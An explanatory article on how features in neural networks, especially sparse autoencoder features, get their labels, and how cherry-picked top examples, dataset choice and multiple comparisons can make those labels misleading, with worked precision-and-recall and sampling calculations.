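# Cherry-picked examples and misleading feature labels in neural network interpretability, and how to check them

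## What a feature is and how it gets its label

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Much of this work splits the network's internal activity into small units, called features, and gives each one a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "legal terms". Other people may then monitor a model by watching one feature, or turn another up to change what the model writes, and they rely on the labels being accurate. Labels are usually based on a small number of inputs.

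### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called its activations. At certain points, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and each position in the list at those points is called a neuron.

Some neurons respond almost entirely to one thing, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers).

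What counts as "one thing" is partly a matter of judgement. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) concede in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that it depends on where one draws the line between a single concept and a bundle of related ones. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also allow for concepts that a network reuses consistently but people have no word for. So a neuron that seems to respond to a jumble of things might be responding to something coherent but unfamiliar, though this is unlikely when the jumble includes Korean text and HTTP requests.

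The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions (the length of the list of numbers). Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations. Only two directions can be exactly perpendicular in two dimensions, but more can fit if they overlap somewhat. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial input properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was rare, the network stored additional ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular. This overlap causes interference, which means the presence of one property looks like a faint presence of others. Interference is less of a problem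 when properties are rare, because they seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can cut small amounts of noise to zero. If concepts lie along directions that run across the neurons, each neuron responds to several concepts and looks polysemantic.

For large language models this remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. In a small counterexample from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each have a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts that case perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other three quarters of cases, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2,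 about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions and not on single neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Let x be the list of activations at one layer for one token. The encoder computes

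f = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W has one row per feature, b holds one number per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The value of feature i is therefore the overlap between x and row i of W, plus the constant bᵢ, or zero if that sum is negative. With an overlap of 3.2 and a constant of −2, the value is 1.2; with an overlap of 1.5 it is 0. A feature fires on a token when its value is above zero, and the size of the value is its activation. The decoder then rebuilds the original list,

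x̂ = Vf + c

where each column of V is the direction that belongs to one feature and c is a constant. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

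The standard SAE penalises the sum of the feature values, not the number of features that fire. Barez and colleagues explain that a tiny change in a feature's value almost never changes the count, so the count gives training no slope to follow. The sum does give a slope, but the SAE could halve every value in f and double every column of V, which would leave x̂ unchanged and halve the penalty without switching off any features. Researchers prevent this by holding the columns of V at length 1.

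In their main run, Bricken and colleagues turned the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features, using 8 billion lists of activations as training data. Later dictionaries are larger. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1% usually fire on any one input.

There is evidence that the features are easier to interpret than neurons. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about them, and 12 for features, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The test used only one rater and one very small model, and the team still suspected that some polysemanticity remained among the weak activations.

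The SAE training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not those features match human concepts. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of SAE reliability, accordingly calls an SAE feature "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept". Usage in the field is often looser. Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for a recognisable property of the input, and Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in activation space that predicts and influences a given concept. Under either definition, calling something "the rivers feature" assumes that the label is right. It is safer to use "feature" only for the unit itself, a neuron or an SAE direction that takes a value on every input, and to leave open what it represents.

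### From firing to label

A trained SAE has numbered features without names. To name them, researchers choose a corpus, cut it into short passages and run the model on these with the SAE attached. They store each feature's activation at each token. Then, for each feature, they keep the top examples, which are the passages where its activation is highest.

To label a feature, someone reads the examples and describes what they share. Kim and colleagues describe one feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests typing errors. A reader who looks only for a shared topic could miss the second pattern.

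No team can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so a language model, the explainer, usually writes the labels. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts pages on the features of many models, has a method called *np_max-act* that gives the explainer the tokens with the highest activations and 24 tokens of text around each peak, and requires a concise answer. A variant, *np_max-act-logits*, adds the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. A concise answer leaves little room to describe a feature with several meanings, though some explainers manage it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prints the labels that GPT-4 wrote for the first five features in one of its dictionaries. One label covers the number 5 and adds that personal names and some nouns produce weaker activations. Another is "actions performed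 by a subject or object", which would fit a large share of English verbs. After the explainer writes a label, a second language model, the scorer, may test how well it predicts the feature's activations on other text.

The last step is publication on a feature page. Neuronpedia's pages show top examples, output tokens, the density (the share of tokens on which the feature fires) and a box where visitors can try their own text. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled feature 4858 of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google DeepMind, as 'occurrences of the term "page" along with variations or modifications of it'. The feature's page lists the source text as 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, and gives a density of 0.030%. If the density refers to those passages, the feature fired on about 1,400 tokens.

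The page also lists the output tokens that the feature pushes up most, starting with "page", "Page" and "pages". These agree with the label, but they are only a rough guide to what the model does. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's effect on the output is close to linear in a one-layer model, so such a list is nearly accurate there. Feature 4858 is in layer 5 of a deeper model, and later layers can alter its effect.

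Someone checking the label would also want to know how many of the 1,400 firings involve the word "page", and how often "page" occurs in those 4.7 million tokens without the feature firing. Neither number is on the page.

An explainer reads far fewer firings than its label covers. On another Neuronpedia page, the explainer's setting is named "eleuther_acts_top20", which suggests that it reads the top twenty examples. That page lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens and a density of 0.046%, or roughly 1,450 firings. Twenty examples would be about 1.4% of those firings, and they would be the strongest ones, where features tend to look cleanest. The label is worded as a description of every firing, including those on future inputs, but it is a hypothesis based on a few examples.

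### Three claims in one label

A label such as "Arabic script" can imply three separate things: that the feature fires only on Arabic script, that it fires on all Arabic script, and that it makes the model respond to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues tested all three for one feature, which they picked partly because a program can recognise Arabic characters.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the first claim was mostly right. The second was weaker, because in a random sample the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired in exactly those places. To test the third claim, the team set the feature to zero while the model ran, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

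A feature can fire on one token and mainly affect the prediction of another. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires only on apostrophes, though not on all of them; two other features cover apostrophes in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". Their chart, however, shows that the feature also fires weakly on some other punctuation. When they removed the feature, the prediction that fell most was for "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. A label that an explainer bases on inputs alone can miss this effect on the output.

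A feature sometimes fails to fire on inputs that fit its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one known cause, absorption, in which a general feature for "math" does not fire on inputs where a narrower feature for "algebra" does. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one active feature than for two.

The third claim needs separate evidence, because a feature can fire in a tidy pattern that comes from the text alone. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new features still fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Someone could have labelled these features correctly and learned nothing about a trained model.

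### Precision and recall, with an invented example

Each of the first two claims can be expressed as a number. In an invented example, a feature labeled "rivers" fires on 1,000 tokens in a corpus of 1,000,000. Of those 1,000 tokens, 300 are about rivers, 500 are about financial banks, and 200 have no pattern that anyone can find. The whole corpus contains 400 tokens about rivers.

| | About rivers | Not about rivers | Total |
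|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Feature is silent | 100 | 998,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fit its label, here 300 / 1,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the feature fires, here 300 / 400, or 75%. In the usual notation, precision is TP / (TP + FP) and recall is TP / (TP + FN). The true positives (TP) are the 300 river tokens on which the feature fired, the false positives (FP) are its 700 other firings, and the false negatives (FN) are the 100 river tokens it missed. The claim that the feature fires "only on rivers" would require 100% precision, and the claim that it fires "on all rivers" would require 100% recall. Neither number measures whether the feature changes what the model writes.

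Accuracy would be useless here, because the feature is right on 999,200 tokens out of a million, or 99.92%, while a feature that never fired would be right on 99.96%. Precision also has to be compared with how rare river tokens are. A feature that fired at random would have a precision of 0.04%, so 30% is a strong association with rivers, even though the label "rivers" is wrong for most of the firings.

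Many interpretability papers call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". The first term can mislead readers, because in medical statistics specificity is the share of non-matching cases that a test reports as negative. By that measure, the rivers feature's specificity is 99.93%. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* uses "sensitivity" in another sense, to mean that a feature still fires when the text is reworded.

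Precision and recall also depend on what counts as firing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for SAEs, uses the common rule that any value above zero counts, so a barely active feature is treated the same as a strongly active one. A higher cut-off can lower recall but never raise it, and it will often raise precision.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, low precision with high recall can mean either that the unit is polysemantic or that it represents something more general than its label. The rivers feature has low precision and high recall. The 500 tokens about financial banks suggest that it is polysemantic, but you couldn't tell that from the two percentages alone.

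## How the choice of examples makes a feature look cleaner than it is

A feature's label depends on the examples its writer saw, and a person or a program chose those examples. Four choices can make a feature look cleaner than it is, even when nobody means to mislead: which features a publication shows, which inputs represent each feature, which dataset those inputs come from, and which feature someone picks to stand for a concept. Researchers show clear cases because those are the easiest to explain, and feature pages sort examples by activation because that is simple and takes little compute.

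### Which features a publication shows

If only one in twenty of the 4,096 features in a dictionary had a single clear meaning, there would still be about 200 clear ones, more than enough to fill a paper. The paper's examples could all be accurate and still give readers the wrong idea of a typical feature. In 2015, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte raised this objection to work on image networks, warning that units like the hand-picked ones "may be the exception rather than the rule" (quoted in Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Don't trust your eyes*, 2024).

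One remedy is to choose features by a rule that ignores how clear they look. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, list the first five labels in a dictionary. The list includes "actions performed by a subject or object", which a team looking for clear cases would probably have left out.

Another remedy is to disclose how an example was chosen. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) open *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* with a striking example and state that they chose it after the main analyses, using a rule that admitted only cases with the contrast they wanted to show. This selection does little harm because their conclusions come from results across four model-SAE pairs.

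### Which inputs represent a feature

The invented "rivers" feature fires on 1,000 tokens: 300 about rivers, 500 about financial banks and 200 with no pattern. Suppose its 101 strongest firings are 100 river tokens and one bank token, in random order. The bank token is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks, and 81 of those are outside the top 20, so the top 20 are all about rivers with probability 81/101, or about 80%. An explainer that reads those 20 river examples will reasonably label the feature "rivers", even though 70% of the tokens it fires on are not about rivers.

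Consider a feature for which 30% of firings are on river tokens, 50% are on bank tokens and 20% fit no pattern. The chance that twenty firings drawn at random would all be about rivers is about 0.3²⁰, or roughly 3 in 100 billion. A typical draw would contain six river tokens, too few to justify labeling it a rivers feature.

Reading further down the ranking doesn't help much. The top 50 would still all be about rivers about half the time (51/101). The top 101 always include the bank token, but one exception among 101 looks like noise. But three firings drawn at random would include at least one that is not about rivers 97% of the time.

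This calculation assumes that a feature's strong firings are much purer than its weak ones. If activation strength were unrelated to meaning, the top 20 examples would be as mixed as any other 20. The assumption is plausible, since Bricken and colleagues suspected that their features' weak activations were less clean than the strong ones, but it won't hold equally for every feature. Sampling firings across the full range of activations would show how far it holds.

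### Images made to excite a feature

Researchers who study image networks often generate images that activate a chosen unit strongly, instead of relying only on examples from a dataset. They start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The result, called a feature visualisation, usually activates the unit much more than any natural image does. People then interpret it as a picture of what the unit detects.

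Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes feature visualisations the same way as natural images. They used Inception-V1, an image classifier, and made visualisations for units in its last layer. Each of these units corresponds to one class, such as "cat", so we know what it should respond to. If a cat visualisation shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

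At each layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how similar the activations for different images were. They scaled the scores so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, visualisations compared with photographs of the same class scored close to 0. In many of those layers, photographs of cats produced activations no more similar to those from cat visualisations than to those from photographs of pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

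A reviewer asked whether this happened simply because the visualisations look unlike the training images. The team recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained none of the network's training classes. Photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than the visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers, so an ordinary change of image source doesn't explain the result. The test covered ten randomly chosen classes in one network, and it provides little evidence about visualisations of units in earlier layers, where the right answer is harder to know.

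Top examples from a dataset of photographs pass this test automatically, since they are natural images. The theoretical part of the paper, on what anyone can infer about a feature from its extremes, still applies to them. Suppose a feature's activation depends on one number between 0 and 1, with its lowest value, 0, at input 0 and its highest value, 1, at input 1. One possible feature stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1, while another climbs steadily to 1 by input 0.5 and stays there. Their extremes at inputs 0 and 1 don't distinguish them, even though at input 0.5 the first has an activation of 0 and the second has an activation of 1.

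Geirhos and colleagues generalize this point. For any rule that predicts a feature's activations from its maximum and minimum, and any values of those extremes, there is a feature with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong on at least one input by at least half the feature's range. No rule therefore has a smaller worst-case error than guessing the midpoint for every input. This holds for neural networks in general, even if the activation is known only to rise with the input. It is also impossible to be sure from the extremes whether a new input's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Guaranteeing better predictions requires strong assumptions, such as that the activation is a linear function of a single input.

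They argue that the same reasoning extends to top examples, because two features can share their five or ten strongest inputs and still respond very differently to other inputs, even similar ones. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee of reliability, but the team leaves open how often trained networks contain misleading features. Someone who controls a model can also alter it so that its visualisations or top examples mislead.

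People can learn something from extreme examples. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), which Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants saw the images that activated a unit most and least strongly, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They did better than chance, and better with natural examples than with synthetic ones. But one of the two photographs always had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. The experiment therefore supports using top examples to recognise other strong activations, but it did not test intermediate activations, where most of the problems in the rivers example occur.

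### Which dataset the inputs come from

If someone ran the rivers feature on a year of financial news, it would fire most strongly on text about banks, because the news would hardly mention rivers. Its label would then be "banks". *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found this kind of dependence on the dataset in BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT is small by current standards, and the study predates the use of SAEs on large language models.

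The team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four datasets:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia
- 203,736 items from a random subset of English Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that the final layer computes for a special marker token, which researchers often use to summarize the whole sentence. They called each of the 768 positions a neuron, a looser sense of the word than the one given earlier.

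Among the Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Among the question-answering passages, the same neuron's top examples were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described people pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

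To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Some sets were the top examples of a randomly chosen neuron, some were the top examples of a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of the 768 numbers), and some were sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset its sentences came from but not whether they were top examples.

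| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

Top examples shared a pattern far more often than random sentences did, so the patterns were not merely imagined. But random directions did as well as neurons, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples was no evidence that the neuron was special. The patterns were also unstable, with the team counting an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. That average is only a rough estimate, because each dataset had just five to eight sets of neuron examples.

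The first of Bolukbasi and colleagues' three explanations is that each dataset covers a narrow and peculiar part of English. A simple classifier trained on BERT's activations could identify with high accuracy which of the four datasets a sentence came from. If the datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space, the sentences furthest in a given direction will come from a different region for each dataset.

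That explains why the pattern changed, but not why there was a pattern at all. Their second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The neighbours of the sentence furthest in any direction therefore tend to lie far out too, and they resemble it. The team checked this by comparing the distances among a direction's top examples with the distances between those examples and their nearest neighbours. The two overlapped more for directions where annotators had found a pattern, with an average score of 0.026, against 0.010 for the others. This also explains why random directions looked meaningful, and it is the more worrying explanation for anyone who reads top examples, because similar inputs can cluster in any model.

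The third explanation is annotator error. The six annotators each found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so some were much more inclined than others to see a pattern.

The team also considered whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten of 56 neurons. A neuron's top examples can therefore be inputs that are unusual in general, rather than especially pure cases of what the neuron detects. But the illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

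BERT's neurons may still have some stable meaning. The team sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. Within a single dataset, the word's count rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. If the groups were in random order, these shares would be 1.7% for a single dataset and about one in 13 million for all four. Many of these words were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are". A reader of ten top examples would probably miss a pattern like this, because the ten sentences usually have something more conspicuous in common.

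Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets. Using the model's training text would make the choice of dataset less arbitrary, but if one of a feature's meanings produces higher activations than the others, it can still fill the whole list of top examples.

### Which feature stands for a concept

Labelling means starting with a feature and working out what it represents. In many projects, researchers instead start with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and look for the feature that matches it. They usually collect texts that people have marked as positive or negative, test every feature for a correlation with those marks, and keep the best matches.

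If a test for sentiment has a 1% false positive rate, about 164 of 16,384 features will pass it even if none responds to sentiment. Someone who reads the top examples for those 164 will probably find a few that look convincing. If ten features did respond to sentiment and the test caught all of them, about 174 would pass, and 94% of those would be false positives. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

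In a well-known neuroscience study from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. The analysis used 300 sentences from film reviews to find the main directions in which the model's activations varied at each layer. Some of these directions correlated with the sentiment of the reviews at the usual 5% significance level.

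The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 16,384 features and a 1% rate, each feature would have to pass a significance threshold of about 0.00006%. This keeps the chance of even one false match below 1%, but it can discard features with a real but modest association. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among the selected features.

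*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the random correlations as the easy case, which a correction should remove. In a harder case from the same experiment, a simple classifier trained on the random model's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This need not be a statistical accident, since a random network still passes on some information about which words are in the sentence. Researchers can control for this by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and crediting the trained network only with what exceeds the copy's result. Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights.

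### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied Model-X knockoffs, a more elaborate way to control the false discovery rate, to SAE features. The method generates a fake version of each feature, called a knockoff. Knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they are generated without reference to the concept being studied. Any link between a knockoff and the concept that the real features don't account for must therefore be due to chance.

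A statistical model then predicts the concept from the real features and the knockoffs together, giving each a weight. The score for feature j is

Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction should beat its knockoff about as often as it loses to it, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. This makes the negative scores useful: the number of features at or below −t is an estimate of how many useless ones have reached +t by luck. The method selects every feature with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

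(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar used a 32,768-feature SAE on the third layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews marked as positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With q set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

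The paper suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 features are false discoveries. That overstates the result, because the false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, and any one list can contain a larger share of errors. The knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar reports a single run. The claim that the other 75% of the 512 features carry no signal doesn't follow either, because a feature can miss the threshold when its association is weak or when another feature carries the same information.

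More seriously, the guarantee requires knockoffs that match the statistical behaviour of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). He acknowledges this in the abstract but claims in the introduction that the guarantee holds "regardless of the underlying distribution". SAE features fit a bell curve poorly because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian knockoff would almost never be exactly zero. When knockoffs are this easy to tell from real features, we can't be sure that the actual false discovery rate stays below 10%.

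Keeping 512 of 32,768 features also drops more than 98% of the dictionary before the test begins, including any rare feature that responds precisely to sentiment. Even a real association with a concept doesn't show that a feature affects the model's output. In their opening example, Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that ranked first in a test of association barely changed this probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Better control of chance matches would not have fixed the ranking, because the test ranked features by association and the researcher was looking for features that affect the output.

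### The case for top examples

People still use top examples partly because they limit the work. A program can find them in a single pass over the corpus, and even at twenty passages per feature, an explainer has to read about 330,000 passages to label a dictionary of 16,384 features. But twenty random firings take no longer to read, and the program could collect them in the same pass, so the workload is a good reason to read few examples but not to read only the strongest.

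A better argument for showing top examples is that they suggest a hypothesis. A reader who sees twenty river tokens has something to test, while a reader who sees six river tokens, ten bank tokens and four with no pattern may not form a hypothesis. This is an advantage, provided that someone tests the hypothesis on examples other than those that suggested it.

The strongest firings may also affect the model most. In an SAE's reconstruction, each feature contributes its activation times a fixed direction, so a firing of 10 moves the result ten times as far as a firing of 1. It is therefore reasonable to give strong firings more weight. Suppose the rivers feature has an average activation of 6 on river tokens, 2 on bank tokens and 1 on the rest. River tokens then account for 1,800 of a total activation of 3,000, or 60%, although they make up only 30% of the firings. Weighted this way, the label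 covers more of what the feature contributes, but it still leaves out 40%.

A larger contribution doesn't always have a larger effect on the output, either. In the example from Guo and colleagues, removing the feature that ranked first changed the model's activations four times as much as removing the one that ranked 23rd, but affected the answer much less. This example was chosen as an illustration and compares two different features, so it doesn't show that a given feature's strong firings matter no more than its weak ones.

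Someone who wants to rely on strong firings can state a cut-off and ignore every firing below it. If the cut-off keeps only the 101 strongest firings of the rivers feature, the label "rivers" has a precision of 99%, because 100 of those firings are on river tokens. Recall falls from 75% to 25%, because the corpus contains 400 river tokens. That may be enough for finding a few good examples of text about rivers, but a monitor that has to catch most river tokens would miss three out of four.

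## What an outsider can detect from the published evidence

The people who trained an SAE can look at any example of a feature firing, while outsiders depend on what those people release. Some outsiders have only a few examples in a paper, some can open a public page for every feature, and some can download and run both the model and the SAE.

### Three levels of access

A reader who has only a paper's examples can confirm that the feature fires on those inputs, if the paper reports them truthfully. They can also catch a label that its own examples contradict. They can't estimate precision, because they don't know how many other inputs make the feature fire or what those inputs look like. They can't estimate recall either, because the examples include no inputs on which the feature did not fire.

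Outsiders also cannot tell whether the features shown in a paper are typical, or how distinct they are from one another. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses features such as the Golden Gate Bridge and "sycophantic praise", which the AI company Anthropic used to illustrate its 2024 work on a large model. It points out that an SAE places no limit on how similar two features may be, so several features can each look clear alone without being clearly distinct from one another. Good-looking examples can even come from a network that has learned nothing, as with Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights produce features that look about as interpretable as those from trained models.

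Outsiders can catch some bad labels from public feature pages alone. When every feature has a page, readers can draw their own random sample instead of relying on the publisher's selection, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) did with a set of automatic labels. It also examined four features from Bricken and colleagues that fired on the word "growing", and one feature's top examples suggested that its automatic label was partly wrong.

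But the publisher still decides which firings appear on each page. If the page shows only the top examples, a second meaning with weaker activations stays hidden, as it would in a paper. The top 20 for the rivers feature would usually all be about rivers. The page also leaves out inputs that fit the label but don't make the feature fire. A box where readers can try their own text helps with this. In an example from *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring features, a user interested in superheroes found that a promising feature fired for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules. A few typed inputs can correct a guess like that, but they can't show how often the label fails on ordinary text.

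Someone who can run the model and the SAE can record every time a feature fires on a corpus they choose, read a random sample of those cases, search for inputs that fit the label, and change the feature's value while the model generates text. These checks can test all three claims in a label, though no expert could do them by hand for all 16,384 features of a dictionary. They can't rule out that the feature has a meaning that never occurs in the corpus, or show what the developers tried and left out.

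Outsiders rarely have this kind of access to the largest commercial models, so some study an open model instead. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes one such study, in which Ronge and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's style of steering on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found that the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. The study tests the method, but it can't be used to check the features that Anthropic published, because those belong to a different model.

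### How many firings to read

Suppose a second meaning makes up a share q of a feature's firings. A firing drawn at random fails to show it with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all fail to show it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that probability has to be 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 5% the result is 58.4, so a reader needs 59 random firings. For q = 1% it is 298.1, so they need 299. For small q, the number needed is approximately 3/q.

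However, a reader could easily dismiss one odd firing among 59 as noise. To recognise a second meaning, the reader might want to see three instances, which takes about twice as many firings.

| Share of firings with the second meaning | Random firings for a 95% chance of at least one | Random firings for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
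| 1% | 299 | 628 |

By the same formula, if 20 random firings all fit the label, a reader can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a second meaning that accounts for more than about 14% of firings. The calculation assumes that every firing in the corpus had the same chance of selection. Twenty firings from one long document about the Danube would not count as 20 independent draws.

No number of hand-picked examples can replace a random sample, because the formula assumes that each example has a chance q of showing the second meaning. A person who picks the examples controls that chance and can make it zero. The invented rivers feature fires on 300 river tokens and 700 others. Its publisher could print all 300 river tokens, one more than the 299 that would expose a 1% second meaning in a random sample, and readers would see no sign that 70% of the firings don't fit the label. They could conclude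 only that at least 300 firings fit, and they couldn't infer anything about precision from that without knowing the total of 1,000.

### Cherry-picking in counterfactual explanations

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an auditor can detect that explanations were selected deliberately. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would have changed a model's decision, and doesn't involve features inside a network. In their fictional example, Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have been accepted if she had identified as male. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard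 he should have given her the one about gender.

Their definition generalises this. For an input x, let F be the set of models that the provider considers and A the set of methods for generating explanations. Together they produce a set of possible explanations,

E(x) = {a(f, x) : f ∈ F, a ∈ A}

where a(f, x) is the explanation that method a gives for model f. A utility function u scores each one, a fixed rule breaks ties, and the result is a ranking. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1. Intent plays no part in the definition.

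To apply it, an auditor needs to know F, A and u, but can only know what the provider states. Hinns and colleagues show how much this matters with the example of an applicant, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One explanation changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. Another raises her income to €26,000 and her age to 31 and makes her job permanent. If the utility function favours fewer changes, the first explanation ranks higher, with two changes against three. If it favours a shorter distance from the original applicant, with every attribute rescaled, the second ranks higher, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both utility functions are reasonable, so a provider who sees the explanations before announcing a utility function can choose the second function and hide the role of gender. The team calls this omittance, where the provider withholds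 part of the real procedure so that a selected explanation seems to follow the stated procedure.

They distinguish three levels of access for the auditor:

- With full procedural access, the auditor has the stated models, methods and utility function, along with the code and random seeds, and can rerun everything.
- With partial procedural access, something is missing, such as the seeds or the model itself.
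- With explanation-only access, the auditor sees nothing but the explanations.

Detection is impossible if the provider could have used any model, method and utility function, because every explanation could have come from some combination of them. Limits on these choices can help. For example, if a bank claims to use a linear model but its explanations follow a pattern that no linear model could produce, the claim is false.

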